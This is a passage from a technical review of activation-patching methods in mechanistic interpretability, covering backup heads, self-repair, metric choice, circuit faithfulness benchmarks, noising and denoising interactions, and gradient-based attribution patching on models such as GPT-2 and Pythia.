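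In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates combined heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed most to the output. The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the method mislabels them as AND. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which studies what happens to a model's circuits during further training, uses the same sorting rule.

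### When other components compensate

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. Removing a name mover makes it look less important than it is, because a backup starts copying the name. They still expect the removal to have a visible effect, since backups usually compensate only partially. If a component adds X to a logit and backups restore 0.7X, removing it still lowers the logit by 0.3X.

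The 0.7 comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For layers in the middle of the network, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from later attention layers contributing more, and the rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less once the attention layer stopped raising it. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found this compensation in a model trained without dropout.

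It would be a mistake to use 0.7 as a correction factor. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models on ordinary text and measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

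Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than backup behaviour. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step. They think self-repair is usually a manageable problem for circuit discovery, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial compensation. Researchers may wrongly include or leave out components near the threshold.

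The OR gate is also an imperfect model of a backup head. In the gate, both inputs are active on the clean prompt, so denoising finds both. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption, where the first cause keeps the second from acting. If a backup head is inactive in the clean run, denoising copies that inactive state and restores nothing, and noising the head has no effect either. To find such a head, researchers have to disable the main one first, as Wang and colleagues did.

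### Negative components and the score of a circuit

Negative components create a different problem. Noising one of them improves performance, so a proposed circuit can score well because it leaves them out. In Wang and colleagues' results, the full circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's logit difference, while a simpler version without the negative or backup name movers came within 0.1. The simpler circuit scored better on faithfulness even though it was less complete. Its incompleteness became apparent only when Wang and colleagues knocked out the same heads from the circuit and the model, and the model kept working much better than the circuit did.

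The same problem can mislead an automated search. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which Heimersheim co-wrote, the researchers tried a version of their ACDC algorithm that maximised logit difference on IOI. During one run, the candidate circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the known circuit's was 3.55. They preferred KL divergence, which penalises any departure from the full model's output, whether it helps or hurts the task. Heimersheim and Nanda mention this option but still call the problem unsolved, because KL divergence also registers much variation unrelated to the task. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, KL divergence sometimes failed to detect the negative name movers when they patched heads one at a time, so it looks safer for scoring a whole circuit than for finding its negative parts.

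### Why the guide trusts logit difference most

The logits are a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so the components' contributions to them roughly add up. A head that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference on every IOI prompt, whatever the other components are doing. Other metrics give the same head different scores depending on the starting point. If only two answers are possible, the probability of the right one is

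p = 1 / (1 + e^(−LD))

where LD is the logit difference. The table shows what happens when a patch adds 2 to it.

| Logit difference | Probability | Log probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.25% to 1.8% | −6.00 to −4.02 | Wrong, still wrong |
| −1 to +1 | 27% to 73% | −1.31 to −0.31 | Wrong, then right |
| +4 to +6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | −0.018 to −0.002 | Right, still right |

Probability makes the middle patch look about 30 times as important as the first. Log probability avoids this distortion while the right answer is unlikely, but it can hardly rise further once the model is nearly certain of that answer. It also can't distinguish a component that promotes "Mary" from one that promotes names in general, because both make "Mary" more likely.

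Accuracy and rank change only when a logit crosses a threshold. Suppose five components each add 1 to a logit difference that starts at −4.5. Restoring any one of them leaves the answer wrong, so all five score zero on accuracy. If the difference started at −0.5, each would appear to solve the task alone. Heimersheim and Nanda saw the same distortions when they patched successive layers of GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and barely moved elsewhere. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference produced a large increase in probability, after which probability and log probability both levelled off. They still consider accuracy suitable for confirmation, which tests whether the proposed circuit gets the answer right.

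Logit difference also has a serious flaw, because it can increase when a patch merely damages the model's output. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" a logit of 9 and "Rome" 12, measured relative to the average over the vocabulary, so that the difference is −3. One patch raises "Paris" to 12. Another damages the output so badly that both cities fall to 2. Both patches bring the difference to 0, and if the clean run's difference is +3, both get a normalised effect of 0.5, even though only the first has moved any information about Paris. Denoising is especially prone to this error because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so any general damage lowers that answer's logit most.

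The remedy is to look at the logit or log probability of each answer separately. In the second case the logit of "Paris" fell from 9 to 2, and a genuine restoration would not lower it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many metrics for every experiment, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and keeping them in one table with a row per experiment. The metrics can include internal quantities, such as how much a name mover attends to the indirect object. Agreement between metrics is stronger evidence than any one of them, and when they disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most.

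## How circuit researchers adopted and tested the advice

Citations are a poor measure of how closely researchers follow the two papers' advice. Some researchers cite both papers but use settings other than the recommended ones, and others follow the recommendations without citing either.

### Adoption in practice

The clearest case of adoption is a benchmark. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods for finding circuits on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They pair every prompt with fixed altered versions, called counterfactual inputs, which supply the patched activations. They score circuits by logit difference, and cite Zhang and Nanda's recommendation as their reason. Their faithfulness formula is

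f = (LD circuit − LD empty) / (LD model − LD empty)

where "empty" means the model with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, −3 for the empty circuit and 2.4 for the proposed circuit, then f = 5.4/6 = 0.9.

Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. One score is the area under the curve of f against size, and the other is the area between that curve and 1. A circuit that omits negative components may reach f = 1.3, which improves the first score and worsens the second. Heimersheim and Nanda had called the treatment of negative components an unsolved problem. The benchmark handles it by using the first score for finding components that help with the task and the second for finding components that reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

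Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, cite both papers and follow most of their advice. They studied why models miscount letters, using pairs such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of a's in ada is". Their metric is the logit of the right count minus the average logit of the two most likely wrong ones, normalised as in Zhang and Nanda's paper. For patching, they rejected a metric based on the gap in probability between the model's answer and the right one. They considered it too sensitive to small logit changes when the right answer is already suppressed, which makes the results noisy. They patched by denoising and concluded that MLPs in the last two layers suppress the right count. Noising the same MLPs would show whether they also suppress it when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt.

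Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, still measure effects in probability. They gave models examples of a relation, such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?", and corrupted the prompt by replacing the first word of each example. They then inserted each attention head's average clean activation and recorded the change in the probability of the expected word. Most heads scored close to zero and a few scored high. Probability may exaggerate this contrast, because it understates effects on very unlikely words. They wanted the few heads that help most, so missing harmful heads matters less than it would in a search for a full circuit. But their main finding is that these heads barely overlap with the heads that represent a concept consistently across question formats, so ranking the heads by logit difference would be a useful check.

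The library *reward-lens* offers noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, as the guide describes them, although its reference list contains neither paper. The guide recommends closely matched prompts, but the library pairs a preferred and a rejected response to the same request, which can differ in almost every word. In one such pair, patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30.3, while the average reward gap between the two responses in that category was 6.4. Unless this pair had an unusually large gap, the patch changed the reward much more than replacing the whole response would have, so it probably disrupted the model.

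Other researchers cite the advice but depart from it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Luyang Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites both papers but uses log probability instead of logit difference, and it corrupts the prompts for two of its three tasks by inserting a random token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also used log probability in *AtP*, which Nanda co-wrote. Their reasons were that logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks and that, because it is linear in the logits, it might make the linear approximation they were testing look more accurate than it was.

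### Six choices in testing a circuit

Zhang and Nanda had compared settings for patching one component or a few neighbouring layers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much the settings matter when researchers test a whole circuit. They list six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features |
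| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or a value from another prompt ("resampled") |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Remove clean activations, or restore them |
| Set | Patch the circuit, or everything outside it |

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations of patching choices, and some combinations that look equivalent are not. For example, restoring a circuit's nodes in a corrupted run lets clean information travel between them along connections outside the circuit, while corrupting every edge outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this.

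Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit with Wang and colleagues' own measure:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (LD of the circuit) / (LD of the full model)

Wang and colleagues got their 87% score by ablating nodes with averages, separately at each token position. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose to a median well over 100%. Resampled values gave lower scores than averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. The result above 100% worried Miller and colleagues most because it came from the most direct test of the circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described in terms of edges at particular positions.

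A circuit's score also depended on whether researchers averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%, but averaging the two percentages gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences first, and averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

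Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some of the extreme scores probably come from dividing by a very small logit difference. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, although the two differ by less than one logit.

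Miller and colleagues then turned to tiny transformers compiled from a known program, where it should be clear which circuit is right. One model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to its attention head carries only information about token positions. Resampling the connection's value from another prompt leaves the positions unchanged, so the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing it removes the position information, and the model fails. An earlier evaluation had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, so three discovery algorithms that use resampled values, or approximate them, appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and used the circuit defined by resampling as the correct answer, all three recovered it perfectly.

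Miller and colleagues therefore say that "the ablation partly determines the task", and do not prescribe one correct method. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that recognises the need for a name, and mean ablation for those studying how the model picks the right name once it is going to output one. They insist, however, that researchers use edge ablation to test a circuit defined by edges, and test a circuit defined at particular token positions at those positions.

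Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about corrupted prompts, which reveal different parts of a circuit depending on what they change. But they treat the different prompts as showing parts of one circuit, and advise using a wide range of them to confirm it. Miller and colleagues argue that changing the prompts can change the task, and with it the circuit that performs best. The two positions lead to similar experiments if researchers state what their ablation removes. They differ more over benchmarks, where an algorithm can score badly against a "true" circuit only because researchers found that circuit with a different ablation.

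Mueller and colleagues cite this argument as their reason for fixing the counterfactual inputs. This makes scores comparable between methods, but the ranking holds only for those inputs. As Mueller and colleagues expected, methods that searched with counterfactual values also beat those that searched with averages, partly because the benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual values.

### Interactions inside a single patch

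Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a more general account of why results depend on the set-up. A patch changes one component while the rest of the model continues to process the original prompt, so its effect depends partly on what the rest is doing. They show that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(denoised) − Y(noised) + Y(corrupted)

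where Y is the metric in each of the four runs. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run, and 1 in both patched runs. The denoising effect is 1 − 0 = 1, the noising effect is 4 − 1 = 3, and the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The component contributes 1 by itself, and another 2 only when the rest of the model is also in its clean state. In the guide's examples, an input to the AND gate has an interaction of +1 and an input to the OR gate has −1.

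Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure", meaning free of interaction, but this depends on treating the corrupted run as the baseline. If the clean run were the baseline, the noising effect would be the pure one. Neither direction therefore gives a component's importance independently of its surroundings.

They measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, using three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Some of the effects on logit difference were:

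| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 |

Head 9.9 ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, so a researcher who only used noising would mistake one of the main name movers for one of the most harmful heads. Denoising misses the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. They have almost no denoising effect, because the signal they supply is useless while later heads still process a prompt with no repeated name, but all nine rank in the top 26 by noising. These results strongly support the guide's advice to patch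 in both directions.

Closer prompts reduce the disagreement between the two directions. The interaction is roughly the product of the change in the component, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature of the later computation, so it is zero if the later computation is linear. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped names instead of introducing unrelated ones, the rank correlation between the directions rose from 0.509 to 0.919. But all four induction heads then fell outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, including head 5.5, which had ranked second with unrelated names. Zhang and Nanda did find head 5.5 with a token swap, but they replaced only the second mention of the subject, which changes the position of the repeated name. If Vaidyanathan and colleagues exchanged the two names throughout, that position would stay the same and the induction heads' signal would change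 little. Researchers who follow the recommendation to use symmetric token replacement therefore still have to choose which tokens to swap.

Interactions between groups of heads also affect faithfulness scores. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted, which cannot be predicted by adding up the effects of single heads.

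Vaidyanathan and colleagues use interactions as a diagnostic rather than trying to remove them from the results. A large interaction is a sign that a component's effect depends on the prompts or on other components, and that a ranking of single heads may miss part of the mechanism, but it doesn't identify the cause. Three backup heads with negative interactions (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Head 10.2 had an interaction of only −0.07, yet its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these numbers because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by knocking out whole groups, which is impractical in most larger models.

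### Estimating patches with gradients

Measuring even single effects becomes too expensive in a large model. On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, counting each position separately, and each one needs its own run. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect as

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) · gradient

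The gradient measures how fast the metric changes with each entry of the activation. If patching would lower a neuron's activation by 0.3 and the gradient is 4, the estimated effect is −1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by these estimates and then actually patching the top ones. This reveals which of the top components had overestimated effects, but it misses important components ranked too low to be checked.

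They found two common causes of such misses, saturated attention and cancellation. For saturation, suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s. At s = 8 the weight is 0.9997 and the gradient is about 0.0003. If the patch lowers the score to −2, the weight drops to 0.12, but the gradient gives a predicted drop of 0.003. For cancellation, suppose a component's direct effect is +1.0 and its effect through later layers is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. A modest error that turns −0.9 into −1.0 makes the estimated total zero.

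Their corrected method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It handles cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching already found the important components with less compute than the other fast methods they tried, and the corrections further reduced the number it missed. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to affect different components on different prompts.

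Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises further downstream, in the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, then

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

This curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. The gradient method's error and Vaidyanathan and colleagues' interaction are both curvature terms, but the error involves only the component's change, while the interaction also involves the change in the rest of the model. A more accurate gradient method therefore estimates the noising or denoising effect better, but the two effects still differ.

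Zhang and Wang compute this term with one extra backward pass and add it to the estimate as a correction. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. If the estimate is 0.4 and the correction is 0.3, the score is 0.75 and the corrected estimate is 0.7. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. For large changes, they split the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

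| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On IOI in Pythia-410M, the change was so large that the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps left most of the error, so researchers would still have to patch the important heads directly. Zhang and Wang also left Kramár and colleagues' method out of their main comparison because it works on different units, so the comparison doesn't show which correction is better.

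Even measuring each edge's effect exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, patching every edge individually gave the best IOI circuits for GPT-2 small, with an average distance of 0.02 from the full model's behaviour. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the distance was 0.49, compared with 0.16 for attribution patching. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

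In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used attribution patching on two models that control robots. They altered the written instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and measured how far the predicted movements departed from a recorded demonstration. The estimates closely tracked real patching in one model, GR00T N1.7, but not in the other, π0.5. Both experiments patched the residual stream, where Nanda had suspected attribution patching might work less well because the changes are larger. The GR00T N1.7 result shows that it can still work there, but researchers need to check it against real patches in each new model.
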